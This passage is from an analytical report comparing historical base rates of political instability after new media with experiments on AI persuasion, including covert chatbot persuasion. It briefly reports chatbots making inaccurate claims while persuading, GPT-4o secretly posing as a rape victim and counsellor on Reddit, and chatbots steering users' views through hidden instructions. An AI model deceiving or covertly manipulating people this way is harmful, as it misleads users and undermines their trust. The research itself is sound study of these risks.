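| Social media, United States | 2004: none, or 21 years to 2025 | 2008: none, or 17 years to 2025 | None so far, or 25 and 50 | None so far, or 25 and 50 | Strong for protest and trust, none for war |

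The last column describes what researchers know about the technology's political effects anywhere. None of the ten rows has strong evidence that the technology caused the onset listed beside it.

### The share of cases followed by an onset

With so few cases, a raw share can easily be too extreme. If all of three cases had an onset, nobody should conclude that the next one is certain to. A standard correction adds half a hit and half a miss before dividing, where *k* is the number of cases with an onset and *n* is the number of cases:

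corrected share = (*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

The four famous cases, as usually told, are the printing press and the Peasants' War, English pamphlets and the civil war, German radio and the Nazi takeover, and social media, which has not yet been followed by an undisputed onset of instability. That is three hits in four, or 3.5 ÷ 5 = 0.70 after adding half a hit and half a miss. The 95 percent Jeffreys interval runs from 0.28 to 0.97, so the famous cases fit almost any view except that new media never precede trouble.

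Counting fifty years from each technology's arrival, five of the ten cases are clear hits: the Ottoman press, the English press, American newspapers, French television and Egyptian phones. China and American social media are hits only under some datings. Five hits give an estimated share of 0.50 (range 0.22 to 0.78), and seven give 0.68 (range 0.39 to 0.91). Counting from mass adoption, five or six of the nine cases with a known date are hits, which gives 0.55 to 0.65. American social media has 28 years left in its fifty-year window and could still become a clear hit.

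A looser rule would count a technology as a hit if an onset followed in any of the countries coded for it. Nine of the ten technologies would then qualify, or all ten if the United States counts, and the share would rise to 0.86 or 0.95. People arguing from memory are probably using this rule, because they remember whichever country had the war.

### What the normal rate would produce

If *p* is the 63.6 percent chance of an onset within fifty years at the normal rate, the probability of three or more hits in four cases is:

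4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 0.54

So even if none of the four famous technologies had any effect, there would be a 54 percent chance that three or more were followed by an onset. Among the ten cases, we should expect 6.4 to be followed by an onset, and between five and seven were. The looser rule gives no better evidence of an effect, because at the normal rate there is a 98 percent chance of at least one onset among four countries observed for fifty years each.

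All of this assumes that the rate measured since 1955 also held in earlier centuries. The best material for an early modern rate comes from Tilly's *European revolutions, 1492–1992*, which counts a revolutionary situation when domestic opponents hold at least one major region of a state for a month or more. It lists nine in England between 1492 and 1691, from the Cornish revolt of 1497 to the Glorious Revolution. Merging those less than five years apart, as the Task Force does, leaves six. In about 180 of the 200 years no episode was already under way, so the rate of new episodes is about 3.3 percent a year.

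Scotland had fifteen civil wars and rebellions between 1496 and 1745, a rate of 6 percent a year before any are merged. English armies took part in almost all of them, so many were partly wars between states. Tilly sets no minimum number of deaths, so his rates are somewhat too high for comparison with the Task Force's, and he warns readers not to put much weight on his totals.

At England's rate, the chance of an onset within fifty years is 81 percent. If we use that figure for the two famous cases from before 1700 and the modern rate for radio and social media, the chance of three or more hits among the four, assuming the technologies had no effect, rises from 54 to 70 percent. With Scotland's rate for the two early cases, it rises to 83 percent. If we count all ten technologies and use England's rate for the four that arrived before 1800, the expected number of hits is about seven, which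 equals the most generous count the table allows.

England already had the press in those two centuries, so if printing raised the risk, this rate already includes part of the effect. But there is no sign that England was calmer before the press. In the 76 years before William Caxton brought it to England in 1476, the country had at least two episodes, Owain Glyndŵr's rebellion and the Wars of the Roses. That is 2.6 percent a year, and the rate would be higher if the years of fighting were excluded. In Germany, the University of Oregon's Mapping History dates constant rebellion in the Rhineland and the Alpine borderlands from about 1400, half a century before Gutenberg set up his press. The Peasants' War was the climax of those rebellions.

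Political instability did not reliably follow the spread of printing either. Tilly finds no revolutionary situation in France between 1492 and 1541, although there were tax riots and urban revolts. He finds few in Spain and Portugal between 1492 and the 1640s. Printing became common in all three countries during these decades.

### Dead kings as a rival cause

Royal succession is a simpler explanation than print for many early modern onsets of instability. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), by a political scientist who co-wrote a book on the subject, describes the death of a monarch as the moment when European politics was most likely to turn violent. Rivals for the throne stood to lose everything, and foreign rulers had a reason to back one of them. Rule by a child was nearly as dangerous.

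Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell tested whether royal successions raised the risk of civil war in 28 European states over 800 years. A king may die because his realm is collapsing, so they looked only at natural deaths, whose timing has little to do with politics. According to their abstract, which Opalo (2020) quotes in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, successions raised the risk substantially, but less so where the eldest son inherited automatically.

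The conflicts that began soon after the press arrived in Castile, England and France all fit this pattern, and in England and France the new king was a boy. Even the French wars of religion, which forecasters cite as a result of print, began with a succession crisis. Henry II died after a tournament in 1559, and two of his sons, aged fifteen and ten, succeeded him in turn within two years. The two sides were divided by religion, and print had helped to create them, but the succession crisis determined when they fought.

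The danger to rulers also fell over time. The criminologist Manuel Eisner counted 1.1 murders of European rulers per hundred years of rule in the eleventh century and 0.19 in the eighteenth (cited in Kokkonen and Sundell 2014, *Delivering Stability*). Any technology of the 1500s will therefore seem to have caused instability if it is judged against the postwar rate.

### Whether the lags are getting shorter

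If new media shock unprepared societies, onsets of instability should come soon after people adopt them, and perhaps sooner with each faster medium. The measured lag depends a good deal on the starting date, as with the Peasants' War. The next table gives the median lag across all the countries coded for each technology.

| Technology | Middle lag from arrival | Years from arrival to mass adoption | Middle lag from mass adoption |
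|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, western Europe | 11 years | 30 to 50 | 24 or 44 years (German lands only) |
| Printing, China and Korea | 11 or 46 years | Unknown | Unknown |
| Printing, Ottoman Empire | 3 years | About 143 | 5 years |
| Uncensored press, England | 1 or 18 years | 0 | 1 or 18 years |
| Newspapers | 32 years | 7 to 45 | 19 or 29 years |
| Telegraph | 45 years | Up to 20 | About 40 years |
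| Radio | 33 years | 7 to 14 | 22 years |
| Television | Over 40 years | 8 to 27 | Over 50 years |
| Mobile phones, Africa | 7 or 11 years | 12 to 22 | 8 years |
| Social media | Over 20 years so far | 4 or 5 | Over 16 years so far |

A later starting date shortens the lag if the first onset stays the same. For American newspapers, the lag falls from 28 years to 6 because the penny press took 22 years to reach a quarter of households. If the onset falls between the earlier and later starting dates, it is no longer counted, and the lag usually grows. For French newspapers, the lag grows from 12 years to 60 because the revolution of 1848 came before most people read a paper.

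These lags also need to be compared with what the normal rate would produce. If each country has a 2 percent chance of an onset each year, half of all countries will have one within 34 years of a randomly chosen date. At England's early modern rate, half would have one within 21 years. The lags for newspapers and radio are close to 34 years, and those for the telegraph and television are longer. The short lags come from early modern monarchies and large African states, where onsets were frequent anyway.

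So the lags don't shorten steadily over time, although adoption has become much faster. It took 30 to 50 years for the German press and four or five for social media. People in the United States, Britain, France and Germany have now lived with mass social media for longer than Germans had lived with mass radio when Hitler took power, and of these four countries only the United States has a possible onset of instability.

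The African phone entries are the best evidence for a quick effect. Three countries were stable when phones reached mass adoption, and all three had an onset of instability within ten years, though South Africa, the next largest, did not. If the normal rate of onset was 2 percent a year, the probability of at least three of the four countries having one by chance is only 2 percent. But these are big countries, mostly with recent conflicts, and if their normal rate was 4 percent, the probability is 11 percent. At that probability, a search through ten technologies would find at least one such cluster more often than not.

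Across all the technologies, between 7 and 10 of the 32 country entries had an onset of instability within ten years of the technology's arrival, compared with 5.9 expected at the normal rate. Within ten years of mass adoption, 7 to 9 of 26 entries did, compared with 4.8 expected. Chance alone would produce seven or more of the 26 about 18 percent of the time, and nine or more about 4 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that risk rises early, and the result depends heavily on the three African countries.

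### A yearly risk from the same cases

Counting how many countries had an onset within fifty years treats an onset after 3 years the same as one after 49. A better measure is the number of onsets divided by the total years that countries spent at risk. Each country's years at risk run from the arrival of the technology until its first onset, the end of the fifty years, or 2026, whichever comes first.

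Counting from a technology's arrival, there were 20 onsets of instability in about 840 country-years, or 2.4 percent a year, if we use the later of the disputed onset dates. If we use the dates that give the shortest lags, there were 22 in about 740, or 3.0 percent. Dividing these rates by the normal 2 percent gives a risk ratio between 1.2 and 1.5. Counting from mass adoption instead gives 15 onsets in about 655 country-years or 16 in about 600, and a ratio between 1.1 and 1.3. If England's early modern rate applies to the entries from before 1800, the ratio from arrival is between 1.05 and 1.4.

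With about 20 onsets, chance could easily produce a ratio anywhere from 0.7 to 2.2. The true uncertainty is larger because only 17 of the 20 onsets are separate events. The American Civil War, the fall of the French republic in 1940 and the Northern Ireland conflict each appear under two technologies.

A country's own circumstances matter far more than any ratio of this size. Baillie and colleagues estimated that the Central African Republic, a democracy split between hostile factions, had a 30 percent risk in 2002 of instability beginning within two years. Their model put the risk at 3 percent for the same country as a full democracy. They caution that the 3 percent figure is uncertain because few countries in their data were both so poor and so democratic.

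England and Wales show the same thing over a longer period. According to Tilly, they had no revolutionary situation of their own after 1689. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the chance of going three centuries without one would be about one in 400. In that time people there got daily newspapers, the telegraph, radio and television. Davis and Feeney (2017), in *Explaining British Political Stability*, ask why Britain escaped the revolutions of its neighbours in the nineteenth century, and a lack of new media can't be the reason. The entries for Britain under four technologies are therefore better evidence about Britain than about the technologies.

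### How large an effect the count could detect

Suppose thirty countries adopt a new medium and a forecaster watches each for ten years, which makes 300 country-years. The expected number of onsets of instability is 6 at the normal rate, and 9 if the medium raised the risk by half. But counts of rare events vary widely by chance. At the normal rate, the total would fall between 2 and 11 about 96 percent of the time, so the forecaster would need to see 12 or more to have good evidence that the risk had risen. If the medium had raised the risk by half, that would happen only about one time in five. Even if it had doubled the risk, the forecaster would miss the effect almost half the time.

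To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 50 percent rise over the normal rate, the forecaster would need roughly 1,800 country-years. That is equivalent to every country in the world adopting the technology at once and being observed for ten years, and it assumes the normal rate is known exactly. No technology in the table meets those conditions. Social media comes closest, but it spread while smartphones, a financial crisis and several regional wars were also affecting the same countries.

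The ten cases are even weaker evidence. With fifty-year windows, only ten hits out of ten would rule out the normal rate. Even if every technology had doubled the risk, ten hits would occur only a quarter of the time. A count like this can show that a technology did not multiply the risk of civil war by five, but it can't distinguish a 50% increase from no effect.

Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) describes Brecke's catalogue, which it uses, as incomplete, particularly for the distant past and outside Europe. The Chinese, Korean and Ottoman rows could therefore be missing onsets.

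### Risk ratios from the causal studies

The studies described earlier have far more statistical power than the count of cases, because they compare hundreds or thousands of places. The table gives their main results as ratios of the outcome with the technology to the estimated outcome without it.

| Technology and place | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, United States | Votes for the newspaper's own party | About 1.0 |
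| Radio, Germany, 1930 | Nazi vote, with stations favouring the republic | 0.8 |
| Radio, Germany, March 1933 | Nazi vote, with the Nazis controlling the stations | 1.07 |
| RTLM radio, Rwanda, 1994 | Participants in the genocide | 1.1, or 1.4 for militias |
| Mobile phones, Africa | Chance of deadly violence in a map square | 1.5 in the simplest model, 2 to 4 in others |
| Mobile phones, Iraq | Attacks near new towers | 0.6 |
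| Mobile phones, Iraq | Attacks across a district, for a typical increase in towers | 0.9 |
| Newspapers, radio and television, worldwide | Civil wars | Below 1, size uncertain |

Only the last row covers the start of civil wars in whole countries, and it is the weakest evidence of cause. The other rows measure either votes or how much violence occurred, and where, in conflicts that usually began for other reasons. The highest African figures probably overstate the effect. Printing has no ratio because nobody has measured its effect on violence.

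The ratios below 1 come from Germany until 1933, Iraq, and countries with dense mass media, where the state either controlled the medium or could use what people sent through it. The ratios clearly above 1 come from media that served an armed group or a government intent on violence, or that spread where the state was weak. The age of the technology explains much less, since radio and mobile phones each have ratios both above and below 1.

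For an average country, when we don't know who will control the medium, a reasonable range for the historical risk ratio is 0.7 to 1.5, with a central value of about 1.2. The central value comes from the lower end of the pooled count because several of the onsets counted clearly had other causes. The count can't exclude a ratio of 2 for an open medium in a country that is already divided. At the normal rate, the ten-year risk of an onset is 18 percent. A ratio of 1.2 would raise it to 22 percent, and the ends of the range would give 13 and 26 percent.

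### Errors that inflate the count

Most mistakes that make new media look more dangerous than this come from small decisions about what to count. The fifty-year windows show how much each decision adds to the apparent danger.

- Using only the famous cases raises the corrected share from 0.50 to 0.70.
- Accepting an onset in any country raises it to at least 0.86.
- Choosing the starting date separately for each technology, whichever gives a hit, raises it to 0.59, or 0.77 with the disputed cases.
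- Splitting one conflict into several can multiply the onsets. Tilly dates nine separate wars of religion in France between 1562 and 1598, which the Task Force's rules would merge into one episode or two.
- Leaving out the normal rate does the most damage. A 70 percent share sounds alarming alone, but chance would give 64 percent.

It would be an error in the other direction to leave out hits where the technology had nothing to do with the onset, because the normal rate includes onsets with every kind of cause. Three of the five clear hits (the Ottoman press, French television and Egyptian phones) are plainly of this kind. Leaving them out reduces the count to two of the ten technologies, which has to be compared with a lower rate that also excludes unrelated onsets. Nobody has measured that rate, because it would mean deciding for each of the Task Force's 141 episodes whether a new medium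 had played a part.

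## How persuasive AI is in experiments and in real use

How much a persuasive medium changes a country depends on how many people it reaches, how much it persuades each of them and how long the change lasts. Most studies of AI persuasion measure how much a chatbot persuades people who have agreed to talk to it, and on that measure the best systems already do better than skilled people. There is less evidence about reach and duration, and it points to much smaller effects.

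### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged a few messages with a model trying to change their mind, and rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across the experimental conditions, the conversations moved participants 9.4 points, compared with people who had no such conversation. Someone who moved from 30 to 39 would still disagree with the statement, so this figure is not the percentage of people who changed sides.

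A conversation with an AI model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Post-training, in which developers refine a model after its main training, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training for persuasion, using 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. That model then picked the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each step. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial one.

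Kokotajlo predicted in 2020 that AI persuaders would gain from learning across huge numbers of conversations. This method did make them more persuasive, but only by 2.3 points for the free models and about 0.6 for the commercial ones. Tailoring arguments to a person's views and background, the technique that worries people most, added less than half a point.

Giving people facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, which also included telling stories and appealing to moral values. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate claims. Across all the conversations, 19 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with nearly 30 percent for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, which moved people by an estimated 15.9 points.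 The falsehoods themselves probably didn't help, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

### Candidates and champions

Voters know more about presidential candidates than about most policies, so their views should be harder to move. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in 2024 and 2025, using chatbots that argued for one of the leading candidates. Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the conversations changed preferences more than video advertisements do. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points out of 100 towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who had favoured the other side moved by around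 ten points. The effect was probably smaller in the United States because Americans had firmer views after years of hearing about Trump.

Nature Asia (2025) points out that Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign. The models also made more inaccurate claims when arguing for some candidates than for others, even when instructed to be truthful.

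Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI can beat people who are good at persuasion. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations, and didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or a model. The table shows the results for ten British policy questions, measured against a neutral chat about something else.

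| Human persuaders | How far they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about a point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

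When the AI had to write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points. Without those limits, it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from 37 to about 12. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much material it can produce, and it may be much smaller in speech or short text messages, where the AI can't deliver 300 words at a time. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones.

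For the last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After each conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from talking to a canvasser. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away part of a pound may not predict larger donations. A similar objection applies to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), in which a conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Signing an online petition takes a few seconds and carries much less risk than protesting.

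In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on these people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared. Each effect came from a single conversation, and it's not clear whether repeated conversations would add up.

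### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a discussion, usually for pay. A company that wanted to influence its users would have to do it while they were using the AI for something else, such as planning a holiday or fixing a spreadsheet. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well that would work in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

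They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota by email. The participants used it for four weeks to get to know it. In August 2026 Velez and colleagues randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody with no conditions.
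- For 1,106 people, it had no such instructions.
- Another 632 people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into talk about jobs and money. They secretly instructed the chatbot to raise it at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

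After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen any mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60 percent by the end. The chatbot had brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations.

The hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to twice that. A standard deviation is the typical spread of answers among the people surveyed. The single open conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot measure. The hidden persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

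Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Among people the chatbot reached, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of 0.36. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often, but their views changed no more. The arguments were probably too brief. A typical conversation with hidden persuasion contained 54 words about basic income, compared with the 212 the AI wrote when it argued openly.

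The comparison also favours the open conversation because the survey measured its effect within minutes, while people might have read the hidden arguments weeks before. When a chance to raise the topic had come up within 24 hours of the survey, the hidden arguments had an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations on the people they reached. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as those Hackenburg and colleagues measured, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05 after several months. That decline could close much of the tenfold gap.

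Participants with the secretly persuasive chatbot were more likely than the second group to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, about 0.12 standard deviations, and the first group didn't use the chatbot noticeably less during the study.

Velez and colleagues list reasons why a real attempt might persuade people more or less than the one they tested. Views on abortion or a presidential candidate would be harder to change than views on basic income, and unpaid users might give the chatbot fewer chances to persuade them. But a company could train a model to persuade instead of adding a few lines to its instructions, and could repeat the arguments for years. The study is good evidence that a quiet change to a chatbot's instructions has little effect within two months, but weaker evidence about more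 determined attempts.

### Elections and influence operations in 2026

Few people bring up elections with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 percent of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. Politics and social issues in general came up in nearly 6 percent. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that 5 to 18 percent of queries in two other collections were political and that most of these asked for facts. In a Pew survey, 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

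Campaigns therefore tried to start the conversations themselves. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a growing number used chatbots to text voters, using material the campaign had approved. One system could hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who had described himself as "personally pretty against AI", was among the users.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in one campaign only 1.7 percent of the voters contacted replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted a million people would get about 17,000 replies, and 1,700 to 3,400 people would stay that long. If the chatbot changed the votes of 21 percent of everyone who replied, the same share that changed their opinion in the open conversation about basic income,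 the campaign would gain about 3,600 votes, or 0.4 percent of the people it texted. If it changed the votes of 21 percent of only those who stayed, the campaign would gain 360 to 710. Gains of this size could decide a very close race, but these estimates assume that voters would give up a candidate as readily as an opinion on basic income.

Tadepalli also reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of the spending and lost badly. The polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, and Tadepalli argues that effective AI messages should have produced a late swing to the Republicans. This is weak evidence that AI messages are ineffective, because many things decide a midterm election and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. AI may also make advertisements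 cheaper to produce, but they still can't respond to viewers, and AI has been most persuasive in experiments when it held conversations with people.

There is little sign so far that governments have done better with AI propaganda. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's 2024 report, its first on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and several had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts to make them look popular. These operations used much older models than today's. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, influence operations now reportedly use AI for two-way conversations with the public, but there are no good measurements of how well this works.

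AI-generated falsehoods can reach a large audience. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 items that a fact-checking charity had investigated between January 2025 and March 2026, and that people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times. They judged that 66 items had little or no potential to cause harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them, and that the other 46 had a substantive potential for harm, including scams and serious unrest. The sample can't show how common harmful items are, because it includes only items that fact-checkers thought worth investigating, and in most cases they weren't certain that AI was involved.

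### How AI compares with newspapers, radio and television

To compare AI with earlier media, we need a measure that takes account of how many people a message reached. The persuasion rate, which Adena and colleagues used for German radio, does this. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, calculate it among the people who received a message and were not already doing what it asked:

persuasion rate = 100 × (*y*ₜ − *y*꜀) / [(*e*ₜ − *e*꜀) × (1 − *y*₀)]

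Here *y*ₜ and *y*꜀ are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do what the message asks, *e*ₜ and *e*꜀ are the shares that received it, and *y*₀ is the share that would have done it anyway. In 1998, for example, canvassers in New Haven went door to door and urged people to vote. Turnout was 47.2 percent among the people on their list and 44.8 percent among the rest, but the canvassers spoke to only 27.9 percent of the list. The persuasion rate was therefore 2.4 ÷ (0.279 × 0.552), or 15.6 percent.

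| Message | What it led people to do | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper, United States, 1869–1928 | Vote at all | 12.9 percent |
| Free *Washington Post* subscription, 2005 | Say they voted Democratic | 19.5 percent |
| Newspaper endorsements, 2000 | Support Al Gore | 2.0 and 6.5 percent |
| Radio, Germany, 1930 | Not vote for extremists | 36.8 percent |
| Radio, Germany, 1933 | Vote for the Nazis | 9.8 percent |
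| Television, United States, 1940s and 1950s | Not vote | 4.4 percent |
| Independent television, Russia, 1999 | Vote for opposition parties | 7.7 percent |
| Fox News, United States, 2000 | Vote Republican | 11.6 percent |
| Door-to-door canvassing, United States | Vote at all | 11.5 and 15.6 percent |
| One open AI conversation, 2026 | Change their answer on basic income | At least 21 percent |
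| One AI conversation, 2026 | Sign a petition | At least 20 percent |
| Hidden AI persuasion for eight weeks, 2026 | Change their answer on basic income | About 2 percent, or a little more |

The German radio rates come from Adena and colleagues, and the other rates for older media come from DellaVigna and Gentzkow. The AI rates come from applying the formula to the experiments above. They are minimums because they were calculated as if nobody would have changed their answer or signed the petition anyway.

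The rate for Russian television is far below the 65 percent that Adena and colleagues give for the same channel. Their figure measures how many of the government party's voters the channel turned away, while the lower rate measures how many people it won over to the opposition.

One open conversation with an AI has a higher persuasion rate than most of the older messages in the table. But the survey about basic income recorded opinions a few minutes after the conversation, while the studies of newspapers and television measured real votes, often after months or years. If only a seventh of the AI's effect lasted, its persuasion rate would fall from 21 percent to about 3 percent, below most of the other rates.

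Reach varied even more than persuasion rates. Access to Fox News on cable added only 3.7 percent of the population to its audience, and the Republican vote rose by 0.4 percentage points. The independent Russian channel had a lower persuasion rate, but access added 47 percent of the population to its audience. The opposition vote was 17.0 percent where people could receive the channel and an estimated 10.7 percent without it.

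### Will attention remain the bottleneck?

Tadepalli and Simon both argue that AI's skill at argument matters less than people think because it is hard to get people to listen. Tadepalli thinks persuasion is easier in experiments because the participants have volunteered their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly, whereas a canvasser has to start talking before the person closes the door. Simon thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a settled view is harder still.

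Cost estimates support this argument. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. AI makes the conversation almost free, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people, so the total falls by only a quarter to a half. Barnes's calculation that $100 million would buy 30 million conversations left out the cost of finding 30 million people willing to talk.

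Linch, who writes for the research group Forethought, agrees that AI has had little visible effect so far, and therefore places current systems between the average person and the average professional persuader. But Linch also thinks that experiments understate how persuasive the models can be, partly because ethics rules stop researchers from letting them lie. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o's written arguments ranked around the 78th percentile compared with people's. In 2025 it emerged that researchers in Zurich had secretly let GPT-4o argue on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where it posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Its accounts ranked around the 98th percentile. This suggests that dishonest operators could make the same model more persuasive. However, people post on that forum to hear arguments against their opinions, so the chatbot already had their attention.

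A long relationship, such as people might have with the AI companions that worried Barnes, could get round the bottleneck, because someone who talks to a companion every evening is already giving it their time. The field experiment provides a little evidence against this. Its participants had used the chatbot for four weeks before the persuasion started, and weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. The effect was larger among people who trusted the chatbot (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 among those who didn't), but the difference could be due to chance. An assistant that people use for paid tasks is also a poor guide to how companions would affect them, and nobody has run a comparable experiment with companions.

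AI could also influence people through control of a platform. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the case of an AI that decides what people see in their feeds, since it wouldn't need to win their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues add that if rival campaigns all relied on the same few models, the companies behind those models could tilt the contest by choosing which positions the models would argue for. Changes to social media feeds have so far moved political attitudes only a little in experiments lasting weeks or months.

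A company that tried to sway users through its chatbot might also get caught. In May 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, and users noticed immediately. Velez and colleagues argue that outside auditors could catch subtler attempts by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change. Getting caught would probably reduce the effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was worse at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. But these safeguards work only if customers can leave and auditors can publish their findings, and a government that controlled the country's only chatbots could prevent both.

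Better arguments alone would do little to get more people to listen. If a future model persuaded twice as many of the people who answered a campaign's texts, the gain in the earlier example would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the people contacted. If it could get 17 percent of people to reply instead of 1.7 percent, the gain would rise to about 4 percent. Experiments on AI persuasion have mostly measured how well models argue, so there is little evidence about how well they can attract an audience, the skill that would matter most.

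## Deciding how far the past applies and making a forecast

Earlier technologies suggest a risk ratio for political instability of about 1.2 for a new medium when nobody knows who will control it. That is a sensible starting point for AI only if AI affects politics in roughly the way those media did. AI resembles, in different respects, both media that raised the risk and media that lowered it.

### Comparing AI with earlier media

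| Feature of AI | Closest past case | Likely effect on the risk of an onset |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly free writing | Printing in western Europe | Slightly higher |
| Two-way conversation | Preachers and canvassers | Higher or lower, depending on the content |
| Help with coordination | Mobile phones and social media | Slightly higher |
| Control by a few firms | Radio in the United States | Little change |
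| Control by the state | German radio after January 1933 | Lower once the government is secure |
| Open models that anyone can run | Reformation printers | Higher where the state is weak |
| Fast adoption | Social media | Sooner, and perhaps higher |
| Surveillance by the state | Mobile phones in Iraq | Lower |

Printing lowered the cost of copying a pamphlet but not of writing one. AI lowers the cost of writing too, even in many languages and with a different version for each reader. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares this with the factories of the Industrial Revolution, which made goods cheap by spreading a large fixed cost over many of them. But the internet had already made copying almost free, and campaigns still have to pay to reach people, so cheap writing should matter less than cheap copying did in 1450.

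None of the ten earlier technologies could answer a question. The closest match to a chatbot is a person, such as a preacher who took an argument from a pamphlet and defended it in the marketplace. The ability to answer is a reason to expect AI to persuade more people per contact than print or radio did, but not necessarily towards extremes. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. People who check rumours with a chatbot may be harder to frighten, if whoever controls it wants its answers to be accurate.

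AI adds less to coordination, because people can already message one another for almost nothing. Movements that gather online in a few days often lack staff for tasks such as translating leaflets, answering volunteers' questions and planning a march, and AI could do some of that work. The police could use the same tools to monitor and infiltrate the groups.

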